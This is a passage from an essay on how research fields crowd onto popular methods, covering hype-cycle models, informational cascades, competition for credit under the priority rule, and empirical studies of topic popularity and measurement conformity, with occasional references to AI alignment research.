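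Hashemi and colleagues then ask how quickly an investor could tell that the peak has passed. A growing pool fluctuates at random, so the investor can reduce false alarms only by waiting longer to react. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly ln(F) − 1.5, where F is the average time between false alarms and both times are in the model's own units. Allowing one false alarm every 100 units gives a delay of about 3.1, and one every 1,000 gives about 5.4. Each unit is longer when the signal is noisier. The calculation also assumes the investor knows how fast the pool normally grows and how much it fluctuates, which hardly anybody would know about a new research method.

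*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 study, uses a system-dynamics model to simulate how expectations, adoption and the technology itself affect one another. In the model, people adjust their expectations to the performance they perceive, but the media and social signals amplify those expectations. High expectations increase adoption, which leads to reinvestment that improves the technology until it nears a performance limit. The simulations produce an overshoot, then a temporary slowdown in adoption after disappointing performance, and then a recovery as the technology improves. The depth and timing of the disappointment depend strongly on how the media respond, how slowly people adjust their expectations and how fast developers learn.

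In this model, a recovery is a sign of merit because it follows real improvement. But that merit is partly a result of the earlier hype, which attracted the customers whose money paid for the improvement. A rival might have become just as good with the same money, so the recovery does not show that people backed the right technology. The simulations are also preliminary and still need to be calibrated with evidence from industry. They show that these feedback loops can produce a hype cycle, but do not establish that they usually do.

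In *Mirage of maturity* (2026, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*), Akiyama, Long and Yoshida challenge the link between recovery and merit. They assume that social dynamics alone drive expectations and still obtain the full pattern of rise, fall and recovery, whereas Hashemi and colleagues used their model only for the boom and the collapse. If Akiyama and colleagues are right, a public record of expectations could look exactly like Gartner's curve even if the recovery had nothing to do with the technology's maturity or its spread among users.

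How much this matters depends on how often technologies recover without improving, which cannot be determined from a model. Suppose that half of all technologies that crash later improve, and that 80% of these become popular again. If only 20% of those that don't improve also become popular again, a recovery raises the chance that a technology has improved from 50% to 80%. If social dynamics revive 60% of them instead, a recovery raises that chance to only about 57%. The curve would look the same in both cases. Renewed enthusiasm for an alignment method should likewise prompt a new comparison with a good baseline, though whether any method has had such a revival is a separate question.

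Unpopularity is also weak evidence that a method isn't useful. A useful method can stay unpopular because people have stopped looking at it, or because its supporters have moved to jobs where they need something else.

### A mirror that people act on

Fenn has a reasonable defence against much of this criticism. She presents the curve as "a mirror held up to reality" and originally meant it as a warning to buyers. On its website, Gartner describes the charts as a way to tell hype from what is commercially viable and to manage the use of a technology in line with a company's goals. The curve can be useful for this even if most technologies never follow all five phases, because managers can learn from it to distrust sales pitches when excitement is at its height.

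Fenn also warns against moving too late, which she thinks exposes companies to the most serious threats. She advises them to pursue a technology that is valuable to them even while it is in the trough. Gartner's analysts adjust this advice to the client's appetite for risk. They might tell an aggressive company to try a technology early and a conservative one to wait until others have found the faults.

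This defence supports some advice better than other advice. Advising people not to buy just because everyone else is buying assumes only that excitement often runs ahead of performance. Advising them to buy in the trough because a recovery will follow assumes that recovery is reliable, and *The Economist* estimates that fewer than half of fallen technologies come back. Buying in the trough can still be a good bet if the price is low and the possible gain is large, but the buyer then needs an estimate of the gain, which the curve cannot provide. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that some scholars regard the hype cycle as a folk theory, meaning an informal explanation of events, which seems about right for the careful version of Fenn's claim.

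Another problem with the mirror comparison is that people change their plans after looking at the chart. Steinert and Leifer remarked on its influence over research decisions at large companies, and Shi reports that Gartner serves over 10,000 companies, including most of the Global 500. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that sellers sometimes change what they do to suit the chart. Another had worked with large American banks that relied partly on it to decide how to spend their innovation budgets. A third recalled clients who bought a technology early because Gartner had said it would advance at a certain speed, then couldn't use it because it stalled.

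Even removing a technology from a chart can have an effect. When Gartner dropped "Big Data," many people in that industry were dismayed, and commentators wondered whether the technology had stalled. The analysts apparently aren't surprised by this. One said they no longer discussed their influence on markets much.

These are mostly recollections by analysts, who have a motive to believe that their work matters. Comparing technologies on Gartner's charts with similar ones left off would give much stronger evidence, especially if Gartner had chosen which to include at random. Still, the clients who complained had nothing to gain from flattering Gartner, and companies are unlikely to pay for advice about timing and then consistently ignore it.

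The influence could push the evidence in either direction. If Gartner places a technology just past its peak and buyers hold back, the chart helps cause the trough it predicts. If buyers later look for bargains in the trough, the chart also helps cause the recovery. But if enough people learn to restrain themselves at the beginning, the hype at date 2 in the table above might be 5 instead of 8 and fade more slowly, and the trough would disappear. When many people believe in the hype cycle, whether a technology follows it is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened without the chart.

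Researchers can respond to the idea of a hype cycle in the same way, even without consulting Gartner's charts. They might keep working on a method because they take a bad result for an ordinary trough, or leave it because they take a crowded conference session for the peak. Both are poor reasons, because neither has anything to do with how well the method performs.

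## When is it rational to work on what others work on?

A crowded conference session is weak evidence that a method has peaked, but it may be decent evidence that the method is good. The people attending have presumably looked into it, and some know things a newcomer doesn't. However, economists have shown how a group of sensible people who reason this way can all make the same mistake.

A project's value to a researcher also depends on how many rivals are working on it, because of the priority rule, the convention that credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Copying others for information and competing for credit can both fill a field with people doing the same thing, without anyone being irrational, but the two kinds of crowding should end differently.

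### How a sensible group copies a mistake

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, mentions academics who pick a "hot" topic as an example of following others. In his simplest example, 100 diners arrive one at a time and choose between restaurants A and B. General opinion favours A by 51% to 49%, and each diner also has a private tip, all of them equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A.

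The second diner can work out that the first diner's tip favored A. That cancels out her own tip for B, so she follows general opinion and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All hundred people eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third and everyone after would have chosen B. She loses nothing by choosing A, but her choice deprives everyone after her of evidence.

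*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes informational cascades, which begin once a person's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence. Its basic model is simple enough to apply to the choice of a research method.

Suppose teams decide one after another whether to take up paraphrase auditing, an invented method of asking a model the same question in twenty wordings. At the start, the method is equally likely to be better or worse than the established alternative. Each team runs a private pilot study, which correctly identifies the better method 70% of the time. Teams can see what earlier teams chose but not their pilot results, and a team whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

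Suppose the method is better. The first team follows its pilot, so it joins with probability 0.7. If the second team's pilot is also favourable, it joins too. If not, the two pilots cancel out and the second team tosses a coin. The chance that both join is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½, or 59.5%. By the same reasoning, both stay out with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they make different choices.

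After two teams have chosen, a right cascade has begun with probability 59.5% and a wrong one with probability 19.5%. A third team that sees both join should therefore be about 75% confident in the method, since 59.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5) is about 0.75. An unfavourable pilot of its own would lower that to 57%, which is still more than half, so it joins regardless. The fourth team learns nothing from the third team's choice and also joins whatever its own pilot shows. If the first two teams disagreed, their choices cancel out and the third team is in the same position as the first. The chance that ten teams choose without starting a cascade is about 0.04%. In the long run, about 75% of cascades are right and 25% are wrong.

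A field of a hundred teams therefore does hardly better than one team with one pilot, which would be right 70% of the time. If nine teams published their pilot results and everyone went with the majority, the field would be right 90% of the time. The field has plenty of evidence, but almost all of it is unpublished.

The order in which people choose also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else copies them, even if that person is only slightly better informed. People from the third onwards would be better off if the first person were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second person would then rely on their own evidence and reveal it. This suggests that a research field could learn less when its most respected laboratory announces its choice early. Banerjee finds that people who don't yet know their place in the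 order may all want to stop the first few from seeing what anyone else has chosen.

### Why a little news can end a large consensus

In a cascade, the fortieth researcher to adopt a method adds no evidence in its favor. The consensus rests on the first two informative choices, so it is easily overturned.

Suppose forty teams have taken up paraphrase auditing when someone publishes an unfavourable test of it. The test is right only 65% of the time, which makes it less reliable than any team's private pilot, but it still lowers the next team's confidence from 75% to 62%. If that team's own pilot is also unfavourable, its confidence falls to 41% and it stays out. Without the published test, it would have joined despite its pilot. Teams' choices now depend on their pilots again. If the next two teams both stay out, a cascade begins in the opposite direction, and later teams stay out whatever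 their pilots show.

Any public test that is right more than about 57% of the time would reopen the question in this way, but later teams could still reach the wrong answer. With the test that is right 65% of the time, they end up rejecting the method in 62% of cases if it is worse and in 11% of cases if it is better.

The teams may change course even without news. In another example by Bikhchandani and colleagues, there is a 5% chance that the right choice changes after the first hundred people have chosen. If private signals are right 90% of the time, the chance that people's behaviour reverses is more than 9%. People were never very sure of the original choice, so the possibility that circumstances have changed is enough to make them look at their own evidence again, and sometimes it misleads them.

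This fragility separates cascades from most other explanations of conformity. If people conform because they fear punishment, or because a tool becomes more useful as more people use it, each new joiner makes the consensus stronger. Fujimura's bandwagon grew stronger this way, so a mildly disappointing paper would probably not have stopped it.

The real cases that Bikhchandani and colleagues offer are suggestive at best. For decades, doctors removed children's tonsils without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938, some parts of England had half the national rate of the operation and others had three times that rate, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. Separate local cascades would produce this pattern. But doctors also learn from teachers who explain their reasons, so the regional differences don't show that anyone ignored their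 own evidence.

Another case is even weaker evidence of a cascade. Among 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village, the share planting a new hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues propose that this could be a cascade that reversed, but the growers may just have tried a promising crop and disliked it.

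Experiments give clearer evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this research, cites a study in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. Even experienced people can behave as the model predicts when experimenters create the right conditions, but it is less clear whether those conditions exist in scientific research.

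### Competing for credit

A field can also crowd onto one method when everybody knows exactly how good it is. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks what would happen if scientists always worked on the theory with the most support. He imagines that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence favours the old phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51% to 49%, and that an experiment at noon reverses the figures. On hearing the result, every chemist in Europe would switch to Lavoisier's theory. Both before and after the switch, nobody would be working on the other theory, even though it was almost as likely to be right.

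Kitcher thinks a community whose members all work on the option they consider strongest would be badly run, however rational its members. He prefers what happened with continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. A field does better if some members are willing to work on what most consider the weaker option.

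An example with ten researchers shows how far competition for credit can supply such people. All ten want to solve the same problem, and at most one of two rival methods can succeed. If n people use a method, its probability of success is 0.6(1 − 0.8ⁿ) for the stronger method and 0.3(1 − 0.8ⁿ) for the weaker one. The first person on the stronger method adds 12 percentage points to its chance of success, the second adds 9.6, and each later person adds a fifth less than the one before, so the chance approaches 60% but never reaches it.

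The table shows the total chance of success for different splits. It also shows the share of the prize each person can expect if those using the successful method divide the credit equally.

| Stronger method – weaker method | Chance of success | Expected share, stronger method | Expected share, weaker method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 – 0 | 53.6% | 5.4% | – |
| 9 – 1 | 57.9% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 8 – 2 | 60.7% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
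| 7 – 3 | 62.1% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| 6 – 4 | 62.0% | 7.4% | 4.4% |

The best split is 7 to 3. Kitcher uses return curves of this form and derives a general formula for the best number of researchers on the stronger method, (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k, where N is the total number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the two upper limits (0.6 and 0.3), and k measures how quickly the benefit of adding people shrinks (0.223). The formula gives 6.6, and in the table, 7 is the better whole number.

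If all ten choose the method most likely to work, they get the 10–0 split. Competition for credit improves on this, because one researcher can raise their expected share from 5.4% to 6% by moving to the empty method. The resulting 9–1 split is stable, since a second researcher who moved would get 5.4% instead of 5.8%, and the first would get about 5.4% by going back.

The 7–3 split isn't stable, because anyone on the weaker method could raise their share from 4.9% to 6.2% by switching to the stronger one. The switch would add only 2.5 points to the stronger method's chance of success and take 3.8 points from the weaker one's. The researcher still gains, because most of the new share comes at the expense of the seven people already there. People choose a method by its average return, even though the benefit to the field depends on how much one more person adds.

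Under the priority rule, whoever is first takes all the credit instead of sharing it. This doesn't change the calculation for equally able researchers, because each person using the successful method has the same chance of being first. The rule spreads researchers across methods more than if everyone picked the strongest method, but less than the best possible split would. In this example it achieves about half of the possible improvement.

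Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, makes a stronger claim for the priority rule. He treats reward systems as ways to divide resources between research programmes, and argues that the priority rule is especially well suited to dividing them efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. Romero notes that, on this account, a priority-based reward system looks adequate. The ten researchers meet this condition, since a second solution would be useless, yet they still end up too concentrated. The priority rule may be much better than no competition, but how close it comes to the best division depends on exactly how researchers expect to share the credit.

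Different rewards would divide researchers among topics better. *The Function of Prizes*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that science should reward people only for substantial contributions that would not have happened without them, and that this would encourage researchers to coordinate their topics. If the ten researchers' rewards depended on how much each person raised the total chance of success, the 7–3 split would be stable. The drawback is that nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular person.

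A cruder solution is to give a bigger prize for success with the unfashionable method. In this example, any bonus between about 28% and 53% would make the 7–3 split stable. This seems unfair, since both methods solve the same problem. But according to *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016), Kleinberg and Oren showed that apparently unfair ways of giving credit can distribute scientists efficiently, although in some cases no such arrangement works.

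### When crowding is worth the cost

A field shouldn't always spread its researchers across methods. Kitcher's model favors dividing them when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. Dividing is therefore most useful when the methods have similar prospects (p₁ and p₂ are close), when a few people can achieve most of what a method has to offer (k is large), or when there are many researchers (N is large).

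Some methods also need a critical mass. Kitcher considers a second kind of curve, on which the first few people achieve little, the next few achieve a lot, and the last few add little again. If both methods follow such a curve and each needs all ten people to reach its upper limit, putting everyone on the stronger method gives a 60% chance of success, while a 7–3 split gives only about 54%. The three people on the weaker method would be too few to accomplish much, and their absence would lower the stronger method's chance of success.

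Crowding can also be worthwhile because it brings a solution sooner. Bergstrom and colleagues model researchers who decide whether to leave their usual work and enter a race to solve an important problem. Entering takes a fixed amount of time and money, for example to learn techniques and buy equipment. After that, a researcher's chance of winning equals their share of the "scientific capital" in the race, which includes ability, staff, money and contacts.

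In one of their examples, the prize is worth 20, but the racers together give up other work worth 5, which leaves 15 to compete for. Entry costs 4. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob 5 and Carol 4. If Alice and Bob race, Bob has a third of the capital and expects 5, for a net gain of 1. If Carol joined them, she would have 4/19 of the capital and expect about 3.2, which is less than the entry cost, so she stays out.

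Carol's absence is bad for everyone else only if a faster solution is valuable enough. With Alice alone, the expected time to a solution is 0.5 units. Bob reduces it to 0.33, and Carol would reduce it to 0.26. If a solution benefits society by 100 per unit of time, Carol would contribute about 7 for an entry cost of 4, so society would be better off if she entered. If the benefit is only 10, even Bob's entry is wasteful, because he contributes less than 2 for the same entry cost. The researchers make the same decisions in both cases because the prize is the same. These figures ignore discounting of the future.

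Too few people may therefore work on an urgent problem even when it looks crowded, and too many may work on a prestigious one that could wait. If AI developers urgently need a particular safety method, duplicated effort on it could be well worth the money. This argument supports having many people work on the same problem, but it doesn't follow that they should all use the same method, as the example of the ten researchers shows.

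Publishing partial results can leave fewer scientists working on the later stages of a problem. In another example by Bergstrom and colleagues, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, race to sequence a songbird bacterium's genome and then work out how it began infecting domestic ducks and geese. If they can publish the two stages separately, Elton competes in the well-rewarded first stage and then leaves, because his chance of winning the second doesn't justify its cost. If they can publish only the full solution, both stay to the end, and society benefits about 8% more than with separate publication. Elton would stay in either case if entering the second stage cost slightly less. But the example shows why a field with very open publication might attract many people to the easy first steps of a method and few to the difficult work that follows.

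### How to tell the two apart

Both mechanisms put most people on one method, so counting how many people work on it cannot distinguish the two. Li, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly*, found that larger topics attract more new papers, but acknowledged that those topics might be more valuable. Seeing what happens when the evidence changes is more informative.

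A cascade should produce a fragile consensus that can reverse abruptly, and a small piece of news may be enough to change many people's minds. Separate communities may also settle on different methods only because each follows its own first few choosers.

Competition for credit should produce steady crowding that shifts as returns fall. Suppose the upper limit of the stronger method turns out to be lower than the ten researchers thought. At 60%, the stable split is nine researchers on the stronger method and one on the other. The split is 8–2 at 50%, 7–3 at 40%, and 5–5 at 30%, where the two methods are equally good. A small disappointment moves one researcher, and the group does not abandon the method all at once.

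In practice the shift should be even slower because, as *Some remark on the division of cognitive labor* points out, moving a scientist from one method to another always has some cost. If switching costs the ten researchers 1% of the prize, nobody switches when the upper limit falls from 60% to 50%, and only one switches when it falls further to 40%. Like Fujimura's account, this implies that effort will lag behind expectations.

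The two accounts also disagree about how people react to a crowd. Before a cascade begins, another team's decision to adopt a method is a reason to follow, but for someone competing for credit who already knows the method's prospects, another rival is a reason to stay away. Researchers do worry about rivals. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* describes its writer's persistent fear that, after a year's work, another laboratory would publish first, and suggests that many scientists share this fear.

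Most researchers probably feel both effects at once, because a respected laboratory's move into a topic suggests that the topic is promising but also increases competition. Bikhchandani and colleagues note the same conflict in company takeovers, where a first bid often attracts others even though it raises the price. The information in the bid seems to matter more than the extra competition. As a research boom develops, each new entrant could provide less evidence of the topic's quality and mostly add competition.

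The presence of dissenters also helps distinguish a cascade from credit competition. In a completed cascade, nobody works on the alternative, even if their own evidence favors it. Credit competition usually leaves a few people working on it, because an empty field attracts those who want to be first. They needn't believe that the unpopular method is better, and the lone researcher in the 9–1 split knows that it is half as promising.

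### Do researchers just watch each other?

The basic cascade model assumes that people see others' choices but not the evidence behind them. Researchers, however, also share evidence by talking and by publishing papers and code. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) describes scientists as combining their own discoveries with what they learn from others, and also paying attention to grants, prizes and prestige. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 review that when people can see each other's evidence, they eventually settle on the right choice.

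Competition for credit can work against the tendency to leave evidence unpublished, because researchers have to publish to get credit. In the race model, those with strong rivals or little scientific capital have good reason to publish each result at once.

But researchers don't publish everything. A failed pilot earns much less credit than a discovery, and *The Function of Prizes* observes that few people think later replications deserve nearly as much reward as the original. In informal talk, researchers often pass on their choices without the evidence behind them. Someone who hears from five colleagues that a method is promising may be hearing the opinion of one person whom all five trust.

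The model also assumes that people choose once and never learn how their choice turned out. Real teams reconsider their plans every few months, when they already have evidence from trying the method. This may be the most important difference from the model. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 how much occasional public evidence helps when each signal is right 75% of the time. With no public signals, the thousandth person is in the right cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. A popular research method should generate public results far more often than that.

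Teams can also commit part of their time to a method. The basic model allows only joining or staying out, which hides how confident a team is. A team that moves one person out of twenty onto a method reveals more about its doubts than it would by simply joining. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that people generally converge on the correct action if they can choose from a continuous range.

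All of this makes long, mistaken cascades less likely in research than in the basic model, but they can still happen, partly because evidence takes time and money to gather. A team that sees two joiners will follow them even if its own pilot is unfavourable, so it has no reason to run the pilot. The result would help teams that decide later, but this team would have to do the work. In a version of the model where people have to buy information, they stop buying it once a cascade starts. A more reliable test would still be worth running because it could change the team's decision, which is one reason a good comparison with a baseline is more valuable than another quick trial.

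The new evidence also has to be reasonably independent. If a hundred papers all evaluate a method by the same flawed proxy, as reconstruction accuracy may have been for sparse autoencoders, the later papers add little to the first. A busy field can then learn a lot about the proxy and still be wrong about the method.

Fields are also better at correcting the wrong adoption of a method than the wrong rejection of one. Dozens of people use an adopted method and some of them will notice its faults, but nobody uses a rejected one, so no new evidence appears unless somebody is stubborn, like du Toit, or would rather have an unlikely idea to themselves than share a likely one with nine rivals.

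## How strongly do scientists follow popular topics, and how do fashions end?

Cascades and competition for credit both depend on how strongly researchers react to a topic's popularity. The largest studies, which count papers, show that big topics attract more new work than small ones, but it is much less clear that researchers are copying one another.

### Big topics attract more papers

Wei, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Do scientists trace hot topics?*, analysed 315,082 papers that the American Physical Society's journals published between 1976 and 2009. The papers carry codes from a standard list of physics topics, 5,472 of which appear in the data. Wei and colleagues defined a topic's "hotness" as k, the number of papers it already had. Some values of k are much more common than others, so they corrected for the number of topics at each value. After this correction, the chance that a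 new paper will be on a given topic rises roughly in proportion to k^α.

If α is 0, a topic's size has no effect on how many new papers it attracts, and if α is 1, a topic with ten times as many papers attracts ten times as many new ones. From 1995 to 2009, α ranged from 0.52 to 0.87, so a topic ten times larger attracted between 3.3 and 7.4 times as many new papers. The exponent was generally higher for papers with more authors. In 2008 it was 0.74 for papers from the United States, 0.83 for Europe, 0.93 for Japan and 1.06 for China.

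Li and colleagues later repeated the analysis for mathematics, economics and biomedicine, where they had almost 22 million papers. They also compared leading journals with other journals. The figures in brackets show how many times more new papers a topic attracts if it is ten times larger.

| | α in leading journals | α in other journals |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.68 (4.8) | 0.92 (8.3) |
| Physics | 0.59 (3.9) | 0.73 (5.4) |
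| Economics | 0.52 (3.3) | 0.64 (4.4) |
| Biomedicine | 0.33 (2.1) | 0.45 (2.8) |

Li and colleagues were surprised to find mathematics at the top, because mathematicians often claim to choose problems for their intrinsic interest. But the ranking may partly reflect how each discipline divides its literature into topics. The exponents changed when Li and colleagues used broader or narrower medical categories. The gap between leading and other journals is easier to interpret, since both use the same categories within a discipline. It could mean that original work is less concentrated in large topics, or that the editors of leading journals prefer variety.

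### Why the exponent doesn't measure copying

Suppose that all researchers ignore what others are doing. One topic has 100 researchers and another has 10, and everyone writes one paper a year on the topic they trained in. After a few years, the first topic has ten times as many papers as the second and also gets ten times as many new ones, so the exponent is 1 even though nobody has followed anyone else.

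Most scientists don't change their research interests much over a career. In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns* (2017), the computer scientist Boleslaw Szymanski says that the larger the change, the fewer scientists make it. So many of the new papers in a large topic probably come from people who already worked on it.

Most of the measured exponents are below 1, so large topics grow more slowly in proportion to their size. With an exponent of 0.7, if a topic with 100 papers gains 10 in a year (10%), one with 1,000 gains about 50 (5%). Scientists could still be copying each other, because large topics may contain many old papers by people who have since left, which would lower the exponent.

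Researchers may also choose the same topic because they independently recognise that it is important. Li and colleagues couldn't test this, because nobody has a good objective measure of a topic's scientific value. Their data would look the same whether scientists were copying each other or all had good judgement. Telling these apart would require following individual newcomers after something had made a topic more popular without making it more promising.

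A topic's size is also different from how fashionable it is. These studies count a topic with 1,000 old papers and 20 new ones last year as hotter than a topic with 50 papers, 40 of them from last year, although most people would call the second one a boom. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish a topic's size from its "emerging hotness", which they did not measure.

### Safe projects and risky ones

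Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied researchers' choices in more detail by asking how often they try something new. For *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a 2013 preprint published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015, they built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, linking two chemicals when they appeared in the same article. A later article can repeat a known link, connect two known chemicals for the first time, or introduce a new chemical.

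Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals in published articles were repeats. Another 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and only 1.8% involved a new chemical. These proportions hardly changed, even as the number of untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. Many untried links are surely not worth testing, but Foster and colleagues concluded that researchers were missing opportunities.

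Riskier research received more citations when it succeeded. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. Citation counts also varied more for the less common kinds of article.

Whether a risky project is worth it depends on how often it produces no publication. Suppose a conventional project has a 90% chance of publication. Its expected reward is then 0.9 × 8.38, or about 7.5 citations. A project with a new link would need a 69% chance of publication to match that, and one with a new chemical would need 58%. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that innovative projects succeed this often, which would make conventional work the better choice for anyone who wants citations. But they had no data on failed projects, so this part of their argument is a judgement.

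Some scientists innovate anyway, and Foster and colleagues think the best explanation is that they hope for exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had a higher proportion of new links and new chemicals in their articles than scientists in general. This is consistent with the explanation, but a list of prizewinners would leave out scientists who took the same risks and failed, as well as most of those who worked on conventional problems.

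A repeated link doesn't necessarily mean that scientists are following a popular topic. An article that tests a known link and finds it doesn't hold counts as a repeat, as does a careful replication. A field needs both, so a high proportion of repeats could be healthy. It would be more worrying if people kept repeating a claim without checking it, but the network can't show whether that is happening.

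Still, the results suggest that scientists stay close to established work partly because employers and funders reward it. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, Evans proposes rewarding groups, or funding researchers without tying the money to a project, so they can balance safe and risky work themselves.

### Agreeing on the answer

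Scientists who study the same popular question can still disagree about the answer, while the few who study an obscure one may all repeat the first answer. Conformity in results is arguably worse for a field than conformity in choice of topic, because it makes one piece of evidence look like many.

The best example comes from astronomers' measurements of the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy they use to work out the distances of other galaxies. They express its distance as a "distance modulus", a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 0.1 means about 5% further away. Before 2001, published values ran from 18.1 to 18.8, or roughly 136,000 to 188,000 light years. The spread was much larger than the error bars, so many of the measurements had unrecognised errors.

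In 2001 the Hubble Space Telescope Key Project, a large and well-publicised effort to measure cosmic distances, adopted a value of 18.50 ± 0.10. The disagreement then largely disappeared. Schaefer (2007), in *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance*, collected 31 measurements published after 2002 and found that 21 were within half an error bar of 18.50. If 18.50 is right and the error bars are accurate, only about 12 should be that close. A statistical test put the probability of a discrepancy this large at 0.0023.

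The new distances were too close together for their stated uncertainty. Agreement is usually a good sign. Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, cites the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's example of the speed of light, where researchers using quite different methods can expect their results to converge as the methods improve. But better methods would not explain why the distances agreed so closely, because they should shrink the error bars too.

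Schaefer considered two innocent explanations. The papers might have shared data, but he found substantial overlap in only two of them. Or the astronomers might have overestimated their errors by a factor of two, which is hard to believe because astronomers had been underestimating them a few years earlier.

Schaefer also looked at the Small Magellanic Cloud, a similar galaxy that astronomers measure with largely the same methods but that the Key Project did not cover. For the Large Magellanic Cloud, the typical gap between a measurement and the consensus fell from 1.24 error bars in 1997–1999 to 0.43 in 2003–2007. For the small cloud, it rose from 1.0 in the 1990s to 1.2 in later measurements. Better methods should have narrowed the gap for both galaxies, so the difference suggests that the published consensus influenced later measurements of the large cloud. However, Schaefer had only five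 late measurements of the small cloud, so the comparison supports his case but doesn't prove it.

This can happen without anyone cheating. An astronomer who gets 18.3 may look for a mistake, choose a different but equally reasonable correction, or delay the paper, while one who gets 18.5 is likely to publish straight away. Referees may also examine the unusual result more closely. The consensus value might be right, and Schaefer called it reasonable, but the later papers add much less support than they appear to. If 31 independent measurements each have an error of 0.1, their average has an error of about 0.02, but Schaefer thought ±0.10 was still more realistic.

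The Large Magellanic Cloud had been a popular subject for years before 2001, and astronomers studying it openly disagreed about its distance. They conformed only once they had an authoritative answer. Counting the people who work on a topic would therefore not reveal this problem at all.

Such a consensus can move slowly or in jumps. Schaefer recalls that after Robert Millikan published a somewhat inaccurate value for the electron's charge, later experimenters moved away from it only slightly at a time because they were reluctant to contradict a Nobel laureate. Measurements of many physical constants agree until a new standard value appears, then cluster around the new value. So a sudden change in what researchers report may follow a long period in which some of them had doubts and adjusted their results.

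### Are popular findings less reliable?

Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009), in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, tested whether the popularity of yeast proteins affects the reliability of research on them. They used software to extract more than 60,000 published statements that two proteins or genes interact, covering more than 30,000 different interactions. They checked these against experiments that test nearly all pairs at once. These experiments produce many errors, but their error rates don't depend on how popular a protein is.

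Popularity can make published findings less reliable in two ways. Competition may tempt researchers to adjust their analysis until they get a positive result. Or many honest laboratories may test the same ideas, which gives each false idea more chances to produce a positive result by luck.

To illustrate the second effect, suppose a protein has 100 possible partners, of which 10 are real. A laboratory that tests a real partner reports it 80% of the time, and one that tests a false partner reports it 5% of the time. If one laboratory tests all 100 and publishes its positive results, it reports 8 real partners and 4.5 false ones on average, so 64% of the reported partners are real. If ten laboratories do this independently, the combined list of partners reported by at least one laboratory includes practically all 10 real ones and about 36 false ones. Only 22% of the partners on that list are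 real, although each laboratory's error rates are unchanged.

Counting individual statements gives a different answer. The ten laboratories make about 80 true statements and 45 false ones, so 64% are still true. If individual statements also become less reliable as a protein becomes more popular, repeated testing can't be the only cause.

Pfeiffer and Hoffmann found that individual statements were slightly less reliable for popular proteins. Popularity had about ten times more effect on the list of interactions reported at least once, and the large experiments confirmed about 50% fewer of these interactions for popular proteins. Repeated testing by many laboratories is therefore probably a bigger problem than dishonest or careless analysis.

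But popular proteins may have more genuine interactions that occur only under special conditions, and the large experiments would miss those. *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* reports a correlation of 0.52 between how often researchers have tested a protein for partners and how many partners the literature reports for it. Extra testing could produce this correlation by finding more real partners, more false ones or both. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann acknowledged that their data couldn't easily distinguish false interactions from true ones of little importance.

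People can also learn more about a popular topic than an unpopular one, provided that they count the failures and repetitions and don't rely on a single positive paper. In the invented example, about eight of the ten laboratories report each real partner, while on average fewer than one reports each false partner. In the yeast data, the large experiments likewise confirmed 8% of interactions that appeared fewer than three times in the literature, but up to 40% of those that appeared more than 50 times.

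### A founder asks for restraint

These studies describe fields while they are popular. There is much less evidence about how popularity ends, and some of the best-known evidence is a one-page editorial.

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, published in 1948, deals with how much information a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry reliably. By the mid-1950s, people were applying information theory, as it became known, to psychology, biology, economics and birdsong. According to *TMI*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, mentioning the theory was often a quick way to get research funding, much as mentioning oncogenes would be thirty years later. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' group on information theory, asked his colleagues whether they should expand into these fields or concentrate on communication.

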